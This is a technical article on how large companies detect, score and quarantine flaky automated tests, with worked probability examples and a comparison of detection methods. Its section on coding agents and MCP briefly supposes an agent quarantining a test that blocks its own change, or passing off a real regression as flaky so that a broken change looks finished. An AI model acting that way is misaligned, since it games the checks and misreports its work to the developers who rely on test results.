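# Flaky-test quarantine in large companies, and what coding agents should do with quarantined tests

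## Flaky tests and why companies quarantine them

A flaky test is an automated test that can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Software companies use automated tests to decide whether a change is safe to accept, and a flaky test makes that decision less reliable because its failure may or may not indicate a new bug. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Uber and other companies with very large collections of tests therefore run systems that find flaky tests, measure how unreliable each one is and quarantine some of them. The system records which tests are quarantined, and their failures don't block changes while the tests await repair.

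*Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's 2020 book on software engineering, describes an automated test as code that sets up an environment, calls part of a larger system, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. Much of a test's value comes from catching regressions, which are behaviours that worked until a code change broke them. Regression testing assumes that a test either always passes or always fails until the code or configuration changes, as Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two Google engineers, explained in a 2020 paper. Flaky tests violate this assumption because they can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code and configuration.

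Suppose a test for an online shop places an order, waits half a second and then checks the outgoing queue for a confirmation email. On an idle machine, the shop's code writes the email in a fifth of a second, and the test passes. On a busy machine, this takes seven tenths of a second, so the test checks too early and fails. The shop works correctly both times, but the test has a fixed wait, which Bender considers a naive way to handle work of uncertain duration. He recommends checking for the expected result repeatedly at very short intervals, with a time limit in case it never comes.

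Timing faults are among the usual causes of flaky tests. Schroeder inspected 53 flaky tests that developers had already fixed in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub*. Incorrect waiting for background work caused 33.9% of them, and faults in how parallel tasks interact caused another 24.5%. The sample is small and covers only one programming language, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

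### A flaky test and a flaky failure

A flaky failure is a single test failure that is not caused by a fault in the code under test. The shop's test fails this way whenever the machine is busy. If a developer breaks the email code so that no confirmation is sent, the same test correctly fails on every run. But suppose the shop loses an email only when two orders arrive at the same instant, and other tests are placing orders on the same server. The test then fails occasionally, as it did on the busy machine, but because of a fault that would also lose real customers' emails.

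The test report could show the same message, "no confirmation email found", in all three cases. So knowing that a test is flaky is not enough to tell what caused a particular failure. *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017), a study of Google's own tests, notes that if the erratic behaviour is in the production code, as in the third case, ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug.

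### Testing before and after a change is submitted

Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds and tests each code change. Its results are usually used in a merge gate, the set of checks a change must pass before it joins the main branch (the shared copy of the code that everyone builds on). *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes two rounds of testing at Google. Tests before submission ("presubmit") form the gate, and tests after submission ("postsubmit") help decide whether a project is ready for release. At the time, all of a project's tests had to pass in both rounds.

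Google needs the second round because running every test before submission would take too many machines and too much time. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google handles tens of thousands of submitted changes a day. After submission, Google's central test platform runs every test that recent changes could have affected, in large batches. A test that a change has broken takes one to two hours to start failing there, and it can be four hours or more before the developer is notified or the system automatically undoes the change.

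A flaky failure before submission blocks one developer, whose change may be fine. If it happens after submission, someone has to search many changes for the one that broke the test, when none of them may have. Micco notes that the people who watch the builds typically wait for further test cycles before they believe a new failure. More changes arrive while they wait, which adds to the number they have to check.

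### How common flaky tests are

The best-known figures, now historical, come from Micco's 2016 post about Google. About 1.5% of all test runs there had a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing in postsubmit involved a flaky test.

These figures differ so much because they are shares of three different things (runs, tests and new failures). The third is high because real breakage is rare. In three months of Google's postsubmit data, Kondareddy and colleagues counted 7.7 million newly broken targets among 120 billion pairings of a test with a test cycle, or about 1 in 16,000. To see the effect, suppose 1,000 test results include 15 flaky failures and 3 failures from regressions (the 3 is invented for illustration). Flaky failures are then only 1.5% of the results but five in six of the failures.

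The 84% counts new failures that involved a flaky test, and in some of those the flaky test may have caught a real regression. Another Google figure has the same limit. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) reports that Google practitioners looked at 115,160 test targets that had each passed and failed at least once, and 41% of them were flaky.

Listfield reported in 2017 that Google had around 4.2 million tests in its CI system and that about 63,000 of them had a flaky run in a week. His table puts the overall share at 1.65%. This figure can't be compared directly with Micco's 16% from a year earlier, because Listfield counted only tests that flaked within one particular week, while Micco gave no period. A one-week count will usually miss a test that flakes once a month.

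Google sorts its tests into sizes by the resources they may use, and the weekly share rises steeply with size:

| Test size | What the test may use, in Bender's account | Share flaky in one week, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | One process, with no network or disk | 0.5% |
| Medium | Several processes on one machine | 1.6% |
| Large | Several machines and the network between them | 14% |

Engineers chose these labels themselves and did not always update them, so Listfield also tried objective measures. When he grouped tests by the size of the compiled test program, a straight line accounted for 82% of the variation in flakiness between groups. For memory use, the figure was 76%. The relationship was weaker across individual tests, with correlations of 0.39 for program size and 0.34 for memory use in a 1% sample. Flakiness also varied by tool, and 25.46% of tests that used the Android emulator,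 a simulated phone, were flaky. Listfield attributed most of the differences between tools to size, though this explanation fitted the emulator poorly.

Google has since published another company-wide flaky rate, which appears to be its latest public figure. In Google's *Testing Overview* chapter, Bender writes that the rate "hovers around 0.15%", which still implies thousands of flaky failures every day. He adds that tests begin to lose their value as the rate approaches 1%. The 0.15% rate is a tenth of Micco's 1.5%, but the chapter does not explain how Google computed it, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

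Outside Google, the rates vary with what people count. The 2022 survey cites studies that found 0.5% to 1% of tests to be flaky, and an earlier poll of 121 developers, 58% of whom had to deal with flaky tests at least monthly. According to GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020), 1 in 11 commits to the company's main codebase had at least one failed build because of a flaky test.

### What 1.5% does to a thousand tests

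Small rates cause large trouble because a gate asks for every test to pass at once. Micco's example is a project of 1,000 tests, which he gives as roughly the Google average. If each test fails spuriously 1.5% of the time, the expected number of spurious failures per run is

1,000 × 0.015 = 15.

If the tests also fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them pass on faultless code is

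0.985^1,000 ≈ 0.00000027,

or about 3 in 10 million. A team that ran its suite a hundred times a day could expect to wait about a century for a clean result. Even at the newer rate of 0.15%, the same sum gives 1.5 expected failures and a clean run only 22% of the time.

Real suites are less extreme, because flakiness is concentrated in some tests, and those tests are concentrated in some projects. If a company has ten projects of 1,000 tests each, and only one project has flaky tests, each failing spuriously 15% of the time, the company-wide rate is still 1.5% when all of that project's tests are flaky. Almost every full run of that project's suite would then have a flaky failure, while the other nine projects would have none. A project of small tests is likely to resemble the nine, while one whose tests use simulated phones may be closer to the tenth.

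Clustering within a single project doesn't make a clean run more likely. If 160 of the 1,000 tests produce all 15 expected failures, each of the 160 fails about 9.4% of the time, and the chance of a clean run drops slightly, to about 1.4 in 10 million. But clustering does make quarantine effective, because once those 160 tests are removed from the gate, the remaining 840 pass every time on good code.

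Failures are also partly correlated. A network outage or an overloaded machine can cause fifty tests to fail in one run and none in the next, so the same number of failures affects fewer runs than it would if failures were independent.

### Blocked work and lost warnings

One alternative to quarantine is to repair every flaky test immediately, but when Google put a lot of effort into repairs, Micco found that new flakiness still entered the codebase about as fast as engineers removed it. Another is to rerun each failed test automatically. Bender's chapter describes this as trading computer time for engineers' time, which makes sense when flakiness is low but only postpones the repair. A company can also delete the test, but it then loses whatever protection the test gave.

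According to Micco, Google quarantines a test when its flakiness gets too high by taking it off the critical path and filing a bug for its developers. The test no longer delays good changes, but the company loses an early warning of bugs. Micco concedes that this "could easily mask a real race condition", a bug that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.

If a test wrongly blocks 5% of changes and catches a real regression in 0.05%, it raises a hundred false alarms for every true one. As a rough estimate, quarantining it is better unless an escaped regression would do more than a hundred times as much harm as a wrongly blocked change. A regression in the wording of a help page would almost certainly not do that much harm, but one in card payments may do far more, which is a reason to doubt any policy based only on how often a test flakes.

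Developers who have seen many false alarms stop paying attention to failures, and Micco reports that it was quite common at Google to ignore legitimate failures in flaky tests. A flaky test left in the gate therefore protects less than its record of catching faults would suggest, and quarantining it loses less protection. But flakiness is poor evidence that a test is useless. *The Importance of Accounting for Execution Failures when Predicting Test Flakiness* (Haben, 2024) found that a third of the tests that revealed faults had been flaky in earlier builds.

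### Coding agents and the Model Context Protocol

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tests and acts on the results with limited supervision. Like human developers, agents often use test results to decide what to do next, so flaky tests can mislead them. An agent that mistakes a flaky failure for a regression may rewrite correct code, and one that dismisses a real regression as flaky may hand over a broken change as finished. Agents also add to the number of test runs, which makes rare failures show up more often. In *its broken not flaky*, Keleher calculates that if a suite fails spuriously once in 200 runs, an engineer or agent running it ten times a day has only a 77.8% chance of getting through a five-day week without a spurious failure.

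An agent needs more than the word "failed" to distinguish these cases. Companies that manage flaky tests keep a flakiness record, which stores each test's status, score, history, owner and bug report. One way to connect an agent to this record is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which AI systems call outside tools and data sources. The company that runs the record decides which operations to offer. One operation might let the agent check whether a test is in quarantine, and another might let it put a test there. The second gives the agent much more power, because it could quarantine a test that blocks its own change.

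## How systems detect flaky tests from repeated runs

Most evidence that a test is flaky comes from running it many times. Researchers have also tried to recognise flaky tests from their source code, which would avoid the extra runs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that few companies have adopted such methods, and argues that flakiness arises from how a test interacts with its surroundings at run time, so it is not a fixed property of the code. At Uber, for example, some reliable tests became flaky when the company merged its separate code repositories into one, because many more tests then ran at the same time (Subramanian, Korlam and Agarwal, *Handling Flaky Unit Tests in Java*, 2021).

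Companies use three main detection rules. The first flags a test that fails and then passes when retried on the same code, the second flags a test with any failure among its recent runs on the main branch, and the third flags a test whose results keep changing from one commit to the next. These rules can misclassify newly broken tests and tests that rarely fail. A newly broken test fails on every run because of a regression, so the system should report it and not call it flaky. A test that fails once in 500 runs on correct code is flaky, but almost every check will show it passing.

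### Retrying a failure on the same code

The most direct rule is to rerun a failed test without changing anything. If a retry passes, the test is flaky by definition. If every retry fails, the system treats the failure as real. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) reports that the CI system for SAP HANA, a large database product, retries a failed test three times and accepts it if any retry passes. Microsoft also uses a retry rule.

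A newly broken test fails its retries too, so it correctly keeps blocking the change. But if the change introduces an intermittent bug, such as a race condition, a test may fail once and then pass, and the system will record the test as flaky even though the new code is at fault.

To find a flaky test this way, the system has to observe a failure and then a pass. Suppose a test fails 2% of the time and the system retries it once after each failure. The chance that a given run produces a fail-then-pass pair is

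0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196,

or 1.96%. Over 100 main-branch runs, the chance of at least one such pair is

1 − (1 − 0.0196)^100 ≈ 0.86.

A hundred runs expose the test as flaky about 86% of the time. For the test that fails once in 500 runs, the chance is only 18%, and even after 1,000 runs the system has a 14% chance of not having detected it. But when this test does fail, its retry will almost certainly pass, so the rule handles rare flaky failures well even though it can't predict them.

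Finding flaky tests that rarely fail in advance takes many runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that a thousand reruns have less than a 10% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 10,000 runs. It recommends a few reruns for each commit, more overnight, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

Extra retries after a failure help detect flaky tests that fail often. If a test fails half the time on good code, a single retry also fails half the time, and the system mistakes the flaky failure for a regression. The chance that every retry fails drops to one in eight with three retries and about one in a thousand with ten. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that 99% of flaky jobs (groups of CI steps that run together) passed within five reruns. That figure probably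 leaves out flaky jobs that failed every rerun. The researchers inspected 50 jobs that had failed all ten reruns and found that 4 were flaky.

### Retrying under different conditions

More retries don't help detect a flaky test if the cause of the failure is still present. GitHub gives the example of a test that fails because it is a leap year, which will fail again two minutes later. Since 2016, GitHub's CI had compared builds of identical code and retried failed tests later in the same build. Together these methods identified only 25% of flaky failures, and developers had to find the rest.

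The system that GitHub described in December 2020 retries each failed test three times under different conditions. One retry uses the same process, database and host machine, and a pass suggests randomness or a race condition. Another keeps all of these but moves the test's clock into the future, so a pass suggests a wrong assumption about time, such as that February always has 28 days. A third uses a new process and database on another host. If the test passes only on this retry, it probably depends on the order in which tests ran or on something earlier tests left behind.

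GitHub reports that this scheme automatically identifies 90% of flaky failures, but it does not explain how it counted the flaky failures that all three retries missed, so the figure is hard to check. The improvement probably comes more from the varied conditions than from the extra attempts, since the old system already retried failures. A newly broken test should fail under all three conditions, unless the regression depends on time, shared state or chance.

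### Any failure among recent main-branch runs

A retry reveals a flaky test only after the test has failed, often on a developer's change. Uber's first system, which Subramanian and colleagues described in June 2021, tried to find flaky Java tests earlier. A dedicated pipeline periodically ran every unit test (a test of a small piece of code) on the main branch. The Test Analyzer Service stored each test's results, durations, error traces and number of consecutive passes. It classified a test as flaky if the test had failed even once in its last k runs, and as stable only after 100 consecutive passes. A separate job then made CI ignore failures of flaky tests when it checked new changes.

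This rule makes sense only on the main branch, where code has already passed the merge gate and its tests should pass. A failure on an unmerged change may simply be the author's mistake. Using hypothetical rates, suppose that 1% of a test's runs fail flakily on any branch, and that real faults cause failures in 4% of runs on unmerged changes but only 0.05% of runs on the main branch. Then 20% of the test's failures on unmerged changes are flaky, compared with about 95% on the main branch.

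Developers' unmerged branches contain different versions of the code, so a failure on one and a pass on another don't show that the same code can produce both results. If a test fails and then passes on a retry of exactly the same code, that is useful evidence of flakiness even before a merge.

However, real regressions do reach the main branch, and Uber's rule then labels a test as flaky when it is failing because of a real bug. After developers fix the bug, the test keeps the label until it passes 100 times in a row, which would take 25 days if the pipeline ran four times a day.

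A test that fails once in 500 runs has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of passing 100 times in a row, so at any given moment the system probably considers it stable. Requiring 500 consecutive passes would reduce this chance to 37%, but repaired tests would have to wait five times as long to be considered stable.

Uber also built a tool that tries to provoke failures. It runs a suspect test alone, then with the other tests in its class, then with everything in its build target, and repeats these runs on a heavily loaded machine. It also has another program occupy the network ports that the test used, so a test that requires a fixed port will fail on the next run. Fixes to tests and infrastructure cut the number of flaky tests by around 85%, which made it practical for Uber to add automatic retries in CI. CI could then disregard a flaky failure even if the analyzer had not yet labelled the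 test.

### Uber's replacement service

The Java system did not scale to Uber's Go monorepo, the company's largest shared repository, for several reasons described in *Flaky Tests Overhaul at Uber* (Tan, Balabanov and Lin, 2024). The system gave little information about which runs had led to a label, so engineers corrected wrong labels by hand without knowing what had caused them. It offered only the sliding window of recent runs, and its data format assumed features of Java tests that other languages may lack.

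It was also meant to handle classification, recovery and notifications for every repository, and each repository's CI needed extra logic to work with it. Uber had not agreed on how to define test ownership, so CI ignored many flaky tests that nobody was accountable for fixing.

Uber replaced it with Testopedia, a separate service that works the same way for every language. It sits between the CI jobs that report results and the systems that use them:

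| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Test name and realm | Gives each test a unique name and places it in a group, such as Go unit tests, that one platform team owns |
| Import | Receives test results in a common format and labels them by source |
| Analyzer | Applies the realm's detection rule to the test's history |
| State machine | Records each test as new, stable, unstable, disabled or deleted, and logs every change |
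| Database | Lets a CI job look up the tests in its own part of the repository |
| Ticketing | Queues unhealthy tests, groups related ones and files a repair ticket with the owning team |

Uber tracks millions of tests, but each CI job needs only those under a particular folder. Testopedia assigns tests to random buckets and lists which buckets hold tests from each folder, so a query reads only those buckets. Tan and colleagues report that a query takes less than a second.

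The default analyzer keeps the basic logic of the Java system. It marks a test unstable after a single failure in a chosen window, and stable after a chosen number of consecutive passes. For the Go tests, Uber runs the main branch on limited computing resources to expose tests that need a lot of them. Some tests then time out only because resources are short, so the analyzer tolerates a set number of timeouts. It also marks tests that fail consistently because of a bug, since the old rule confused broken tests with flaky ones.

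Testopedia separately receives results from the pipeline that checks changes as they land, where a test is shown to be flaky if it fails and then passes on an identical retry. Integration tests, which check several components together, fail and time out more often, so Uber uses a different analyzer that labels them flaky only if their failure percentage exceeds a threshold. Meta gives each test a flakiness score rather than just labeling it flaky or stable.

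As of June 2024, Uber was detecting about 1,000 flaky tests among 600,000 in the Go monorepo, or 0.17%, and about 1,000 among 350,000 in Java, or 0.29%. These counts include only the tests that the analyzers labelled, so a test that fails once in 500 runs will often be missing, and how often depends on the length of the window. Uber was also exploring generative AI to write fixes from the stored history.

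### Changing results across successive commits

Google has enough past test results to look for flaky tests without extra runs. Its engineers call a change from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, a transition. A newly broken test makes one transition when it breaks and another when someone repairs it, while a flaky test can switch many times in a month. Micco concludes in the slides *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google* (undated, probably from about 2018) that tests with more transitions are more likely to be flaky.

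A single transition between pass and fail is weak evidence that a test is flaky, because the two results usually come from different versions of the code. Google also doesn't run every test at every commit, so several changes may lie between a pass and the next failure. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017), Memon, Gao and colleagues excluded flaky tests and could still identify the responsible change with certainty for only 77% of the tests whose results had changed.

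Leong, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google*, looked for a practical cut-off for the number of transitions (changes between passing and failing) in a month of results from 5.5 million test targets, each of which can contain several tests. They first removed flaky runs that Google had already identified. Removing those found by reruns eliminated 57.4% of all transitions, and removing those found by a separate analysis tool, the "flakiness oracle", eliminated another 22.4%. They then removed every target with more than 14 transitions, which eliminated another 10.3%. The remaining 9.8% of the original transitions were presumably genuine breaks and repairs.

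The cut-off removed 0.1% of targets but about half of the remaining transitions. Of the transitions it removed, 96% came from targets with earlier known flaky runs. This supports the cut-off, although an earlier flaky run doesn't prove that a later failure was flaky too. Leong and colleagues used the cut-off to clean data for an experiment, where a mistake does much less harm than wrongly quarantining a test.

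This rule is fairly unlikely to mistake a newly broken test for a flaky one, since the test would have to break and recover more than seven times in a month. A test that fails once in 500 runs will almost certainly go undetected. Each isolated failure adds two transitions, so the test would need eight failures in a month to be flagged, which would take about 4,000 runs. Micco reports that Google runs each test an average of 35 times a day, which would produce about two failures and four transitions in a month.

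Many tests run far less often than average. In a month of Google data, Memon and colleagues found that half the test targets were affected by fewer than 14 changes. A test in one of these targets that runs at most once per change could not exceed the cut-off in that month, however flaky it was.

### Separating a new regression from a flaky failure

Counting transitions also takes time, and when a test starts failing, developers need to know whether a recent commit broke it. *Athena* (Shah, 2019) describes a system of the same name at the file-storage company Dropbox that investigates each failing test before deciding whether it is flaky or broken. If a test fails more than once within a few hours after submission, the system temporarily marks it as "noisy", meaning that it may be either. Dropbox ignores noisy tests at the merge gate but keeps running them after submission, and those failures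 still count against a release.

Athena then reruns the test on an earlier commit where it passed. If the results vary across several machines, Athena automatically quarantines the test. It also reruns the test on the latest "stable" commit, where every test passed. A failure there suggests that something outside the code has changed. Shah gives the example of a test for a discount that has since expired. The test now fails every time, so with simple retries it would look like a regression.

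To find a real regression, Athena searches for the commit where the test started failing, halving the range of possible commits at each step. It runs the test ten times at the suspected commit, a number Dropbox chose after some experimentation. If the test keeps failing there but passes on the stable commit, Athena notifies the commit's author and the team that owns the tests. It does not undo the change automatically.

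This treats a newly broken test better than Uber's original rule did, because Athena reports the regression instead of labelling the test flaky, and the failure still counts against a release. But the merge gate still ignores the test after Athena confirms that it is broken, which Shah gives as one reason why undoing the change is not urgent. A flaky test that fails very rarely will seldom be investigated. If a test that fails once in 500 runs ran 100 times within those few hours, it would have less than a 2% chance of failing twice and becoming noisy.

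Shah reports that within a few months Athena had doubled the number of quarantined tests, and his team no longer had to quarantine any by hand. He gives no rate of wrong quarantines, so the doubling does not show that Athena was more accurate.

Google also reran new failures ten times, according to Micco's slides, but a fixed number of retries treats reliable and very flaky tests alike. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, instead use each test's estimated flake rate, based on its past failures. Suppose only one change could have broken a test, and a regression and a flaky failure initially seem equally likely. If the estimated flake rate is f and the test fails again on a rerun, the probability that the change is to blame becomes

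0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f) = 1 / (1 + f).

Suppose a test fails, and the failure is equally likely to be a flake or a real bug that makes the test fail every time. If reruns are independent, one failing rerun raises the probability of a real bug to 98% for a test that flakes 2% of the time, but only to 77% for a test that flakes 30% of the time. The second test needs three failing reruns to reach 97%.

Henderson and colleagues assume that a test never passes when the code is broken, so in their method a single pass clears the change completely. The method could therefore miss a regression that makes the test fail only some of the time. The flake rate is also uncertain, because one code change can completely alter how flaky a test is, so the method updates its estimate during the search.

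In 2025, Kondareddy and colleagues reported that some flaky failures still go undetected. Google's build system stores the result of a failed build step and reuses it, so an immediate rerun can return the same flaky failure. Google therefore has a separate verifier that reruns a sample of cases many more times. When engineers checked more than 250 changes that had been blamed for failures, they found 5 that had not caused them, 2 of which the verifier had wrongly confirmed as the cause.

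### Flaky failures that occur together

A stored build failure repeats itself, but the calculations above treat each failure as independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different flaky tests fail independently. It used an existing dataset, built by running the test suites of 24 open-source Java projects 10,000 times each. The dataset contained 810 flaky tests across 22 of the projects.

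For each pair of tests, the researchers compared the runs in which each test had failed. If one test fails in three runs, and another fails in those three and two more, both fail in three of the five runs with a failure. Their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, where 0 means that two tests always fail together and 1 means that they never do. The researchers then grouped tests with small distances into clusters.

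The researchers found that 606 of the 810 flaky tests (75%) belonged to 45 clusters, with an average of 13.5 tests each. In one project, two login tests failed in the same 8 runs out of 10,000. If they had failed independently at that rate, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.0064. Using error messages and code, the researchers linked 25 clusters to network problems and 14 to outside services or libraries. Some clusters had more than one cause.

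The 75% figure depends heavily on a few projects. Only 10 of the 22 projects had any clusters, and in one of them 113 of the 116 flaky tests formed a single cluster. Companies that isolate their tests from the network may have fewer clustered failures. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that flaky failures are independent.

Under Uber's original rule, one network outage during a main-branch run could cause dozens of tests to be labeled flaky at once. Retries are less informative if they happen during the same outage. Parry and colleagues measured failures shared between different tests, not between a test's first run and its retry, but a network fault could easily cause both kinds of shared failure.

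If the earlier test that fails 2% of the time also fails 90% of its retries because the outage has not ended, a failure followed by a pass appears in only 0.2% of runs. The chance of detecting the test in 100 runs then drops from 86% to 18%. Retrying on another machine helps if the first machine was at fault, but waiting before the retry is better during a wider network outage. If fifty tests fail together with the same connection error, a detection system should check for a shared cause before it labels them all as flaky.

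## How systems score the degree of flakiness

Whether a test counts as flaky depends partly on how often it has run. The earlier test that fails once in 500 runs often looks stable after 100 runs, but it will almost certainly have failed by its 5,000th. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), a study of SAP HANA, notes that most system tests in the product's presubmit suite show some flakiness if they run often enough. *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) reports that engineers at Facebook, now Meta, looked for end-to-end tests (tests that exercise a whole product) that never behaved unreliably and found none.

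If nearly every test is flaky, the label doesn't help anyone choose which tests to repair or quarantine. A flakiness score is more useful because it ranks the tests and lets a company set a different threshold for each action. *On the Perception and Adoption of Flakiness Scores* (2025) lists fixing, rerunning and monitoring as three such actions. A team might rerun a test that flakes 1% of the time when it fails, but repair one that flakes 10% of the time.

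The SAP HANA study uses the simplest score, a rate. It divides a test's flaky failures in a given period by all its runs in that period, so 6 flaky failures in 400 runs give 1.5%. A failure counts as flaky only if the test also passed on the same version of the code, so the rate leaves out any flaky failure where the test ran only once on that version.

### Meta's Probabilistic Flakiness Score

Meta has used a more elaborate score since mid-2018. Its model divides the influences on a test result into three groups: the version of the code, including the test's own code; the "state of the world", meaning the live services and configuration the test relies on; and everything else, such as race conditions, randomness and brief network errors. Meta counts only the last group as flakiness.

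Meta's early attempts to score flakiness treated passes and failures symmetrically, so a test that failed 5% of the time looked the same as one that passed 5% of the time. But engineers usually trust a pass and treat a failure as a hint to run the test again. Meta presents this asymmetry as an observation about software development and says it has no good theoretical explanation for it.

The final model includes this asymmetry. If a test can pass on a given version of the code and state of the world, any failure under those same conditions must be flaky. The Probabilistic Flakiness Score is therefore the probability that a test fails, given that it could have passed under the same conditions after enough retries. The model describes each test with two numbers:

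- pb is the probability of a bad state, in which the code or the state of the world makes the test fail.
- pf is the probability of failure in a good state, and this is the score.

If CI retries a failed test once, the probability of each result follows from three assumptions: a test in a bad state always fails, the state stays the same between the two attempts, and attempts in a good state fail independently. The last column uses pb = 0.02 and pf = 0.10.

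| Result | How it can happen | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Good state, and the test passes | (1 − pb)(1 − pf) | 0.882 |
| Fail, then pass | Good state, with one flaky failure | (1 − pb) pf (1 − pf) | 0.0882 |
| Fail twice | Bad state, or good state with two flaky failures | pb + (1 − pb) pf² | 0.0298 |

The second probability divided by the first is exactly pf. Suppose two tests each fail their first attempt in 100 of 1,000 runs. Both have a plain failure rate of 10%, but retries distinguish them. One fails all 100 retries, so its estimated score is 0 and its pb is 10%. The other passes 90 of its retries, so its estimated score is 90/900, or 10%. Facebook reports a real case like the first one, in which a configuration change broke a perfectly reliable test for a while and the test's score stayed close to zero despite many failures.

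Because the model assumes that a bad state always fails, it has the same weakness as simple retries. An intermittent product bug raises the test's score, so someone still has to find out whether the test or the product is at fault.

Meta can assume a constant state more safely than many companies could, because it fixes the configuration and the versions of outside services for all attempts. Otherwise, a service that recovered between the two attempts would make the test look flaky. An outage that lasts through both attempts looks like a bad state and hardly affects the score.

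### Estimating the score and its uncertainty

Nobody knows a test's pb and pf in advance, so Meta estimates them from recent results using Bayesian inference. The method starts with a prior, which gives a plausibility to each possible pair of values before looking at the results. It then multiplies each plausibility by the probability that this pair would have produced the recorded results. With one retry, for a test with a passes, b recoveries on retry and c double failures, that probability is proportional to

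[(1 − pb)(1 − pf)]^a × [(1 − pb) pf (1 − pf)]^b × [pb + (1 − pb) pf²]^c.

Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, a distribution of how plausible each pair is given the evidence. Meta wrote the model in Stan, a programming language for statistics, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second per test. The calculation uses results that CI already produces, so Meta can update a score after every new result without extra runs.

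The width of the posterior shows how far to trust the score. Suppose that a test never enters a bad state and that every value of pf seemed equally plausible at the start. After 1 failure in 10 attempts, there is a 95% probability that pf lies between about 2% and 41%. After 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. If a company's limit were 5%, only the longer history would clearly put the test over it.

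Facebook advises collecting more results when the posterior is wide or has several separate peaks. Several peaks can appear when a test has a few double failures and little other history, because either a bad state or a very flaky test could explain those failures.

The model can't be used to determine whether a particular failure is flaky. It also treats pf as fixed for each test, although a test's reliability can change when someone edits the code. Meta deals with this by using recent results and plotting each test's score over time, so developers can see when the score changed and look for the cause.

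### How Meta used the score

When a test's score started to rise, Meta's system opened a ticket for the person or team that owned the test. If the test deteriorated significantly or the owner did not fix it on time, the system marked it as flaky and excluded it from change-based testing, in which CI picks the tests to run on each code change. CI could then no longer pick the test, even for changes that might break the code it covered. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that Facebook had too many tests and changes to run every possibly affected test each time, so a model trained on past results selected some of them.

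Facebook calls this "a carrot and a stick". Test owners rely on their tests to stop other developers from breaking their code, so losing that protection gives them a reason to repair the tests. In return, developers who change the code must deal with any failures the reliable tests report. But users also lose protection while the owner delays, and they have no influence over the repair. Removing a test also cuts off a normal source of new results for its score, so a repaired test would need runs from elsewhere to show that it had improved.

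Large teams at Meta also used the score to set reliability goals and to decide when more repair work was pointless. Every test framework (the shared software in which developers write and run tests) adds some flakiness of its own. To measure it, Meta scored the simplest possible test in each framework. That score was well below 1% for unit tests but reached 10% in some end-to-end frameworks. If a test in such a framework scores 12%, its owner can remove only about 2 percentage points by improving the test. Every test in that framework would exceed a company-wide limit of 5%, even if it were perfectly written. To avoid this problem, Meta later introduced a new end-to-end framework that added almost no flakiness.

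Facebook ranked the score as its second most powerful tool against unreliable tests, after retries, which use far more computing time. Facebook described these practices in 2020, and Meta may have changed its limits or enforcement since then. Katalon's *Probabilistic Flakiness Score (PFS)*, documentation for a commercial testing product, uses the same name for a different calculation, based partly on how random the results look over time and how close they are to an even split between passes and failures.

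### Apple's flip rate and entropy

Apple's score looks at the pattern of results and needs no model of what caused them. Kowalczyk, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple*, describe a scoring service with two measures, flip rate and entropy. The flip rate is the share of consecutive pairs of results in which the outcome changed. Entropy measures how evenly the results divide into passes and failures:

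entropy = −p(pass) log₂ p(pass) − p(fail) log₂ p(fail).

It is 0 if every result is the same and 1 if exactly half are failures.

Two tests that each ran eight times produced PFPFPFPF and PPPPFFFF, where P is a pass and F is a failure. Both have an entropy of 1 because each failed in half of its runs. The first test's result changed at all seven opportunities, so its flip rate is 1. The second test's result changed once, so its flip rate is 1/7, or about 0.14. If the eight runs came from successive versions of the code, PPPPFFFF looks like a regression after the fourth run, which the flip rate distinguishes from the flaky pattern but entropy does not.

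If all eight runs used the same version, a test that produces PPPPFFFF is flaky too, perhaps because a server failed halfway through. Entropy then works better than the flip rate. Apple's method can use both measures because it groups the runs on each version into an "epoch" and scores each epoch separately. A clean regression that begins with a new version doesn't raise either measure, because all runs in earlier epochs pass and all runs from the new version onward fail.

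Gruber, Heine and colleagues (2023) explain in *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* that Apple then combines the epochs in a moving average that gives more weight to recent ones, with a decay value of 0.1. In the usual form of this average, each new epoch makes up 10% of the score and the old score makes up the other 90%. A test that scored 1 would then still score about 0.35 after ten epochs without a flaky result.

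Kowalczyk and colleagues report that, in an evaluation on two large Apple services, these models reduced flakiness by 44% with less than 1% loss in fault detection. The scores also helped engineers find two causes of flakiness, which they had fixed or were fixing. Repairing a test shouldn't make it worse at finding faults, so the small loss suggests that part of the reduction came from disregarding some results. That would still be worthwhile for most software, though a loss of under 1% could include a serious fault. Two services at one company are also limited evidence that the models would do as well elsewhere.

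Gruber and colleagues independently tested Apple's measures on a large automotive software project. They collected 100 flaky cases and 100 non-flaky ones. For 85 of the non-flaky cases, they chose tests whose results had varied between pass and fail because of regressions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were flaky, recall is the share of flaky cases the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

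| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 400 builds, but never five in a row | 60.3% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Flip rate, all results weighted equally | 68.1% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Flip rate, Apple's weighting | 79.3% | 58.0% | 66.9% |
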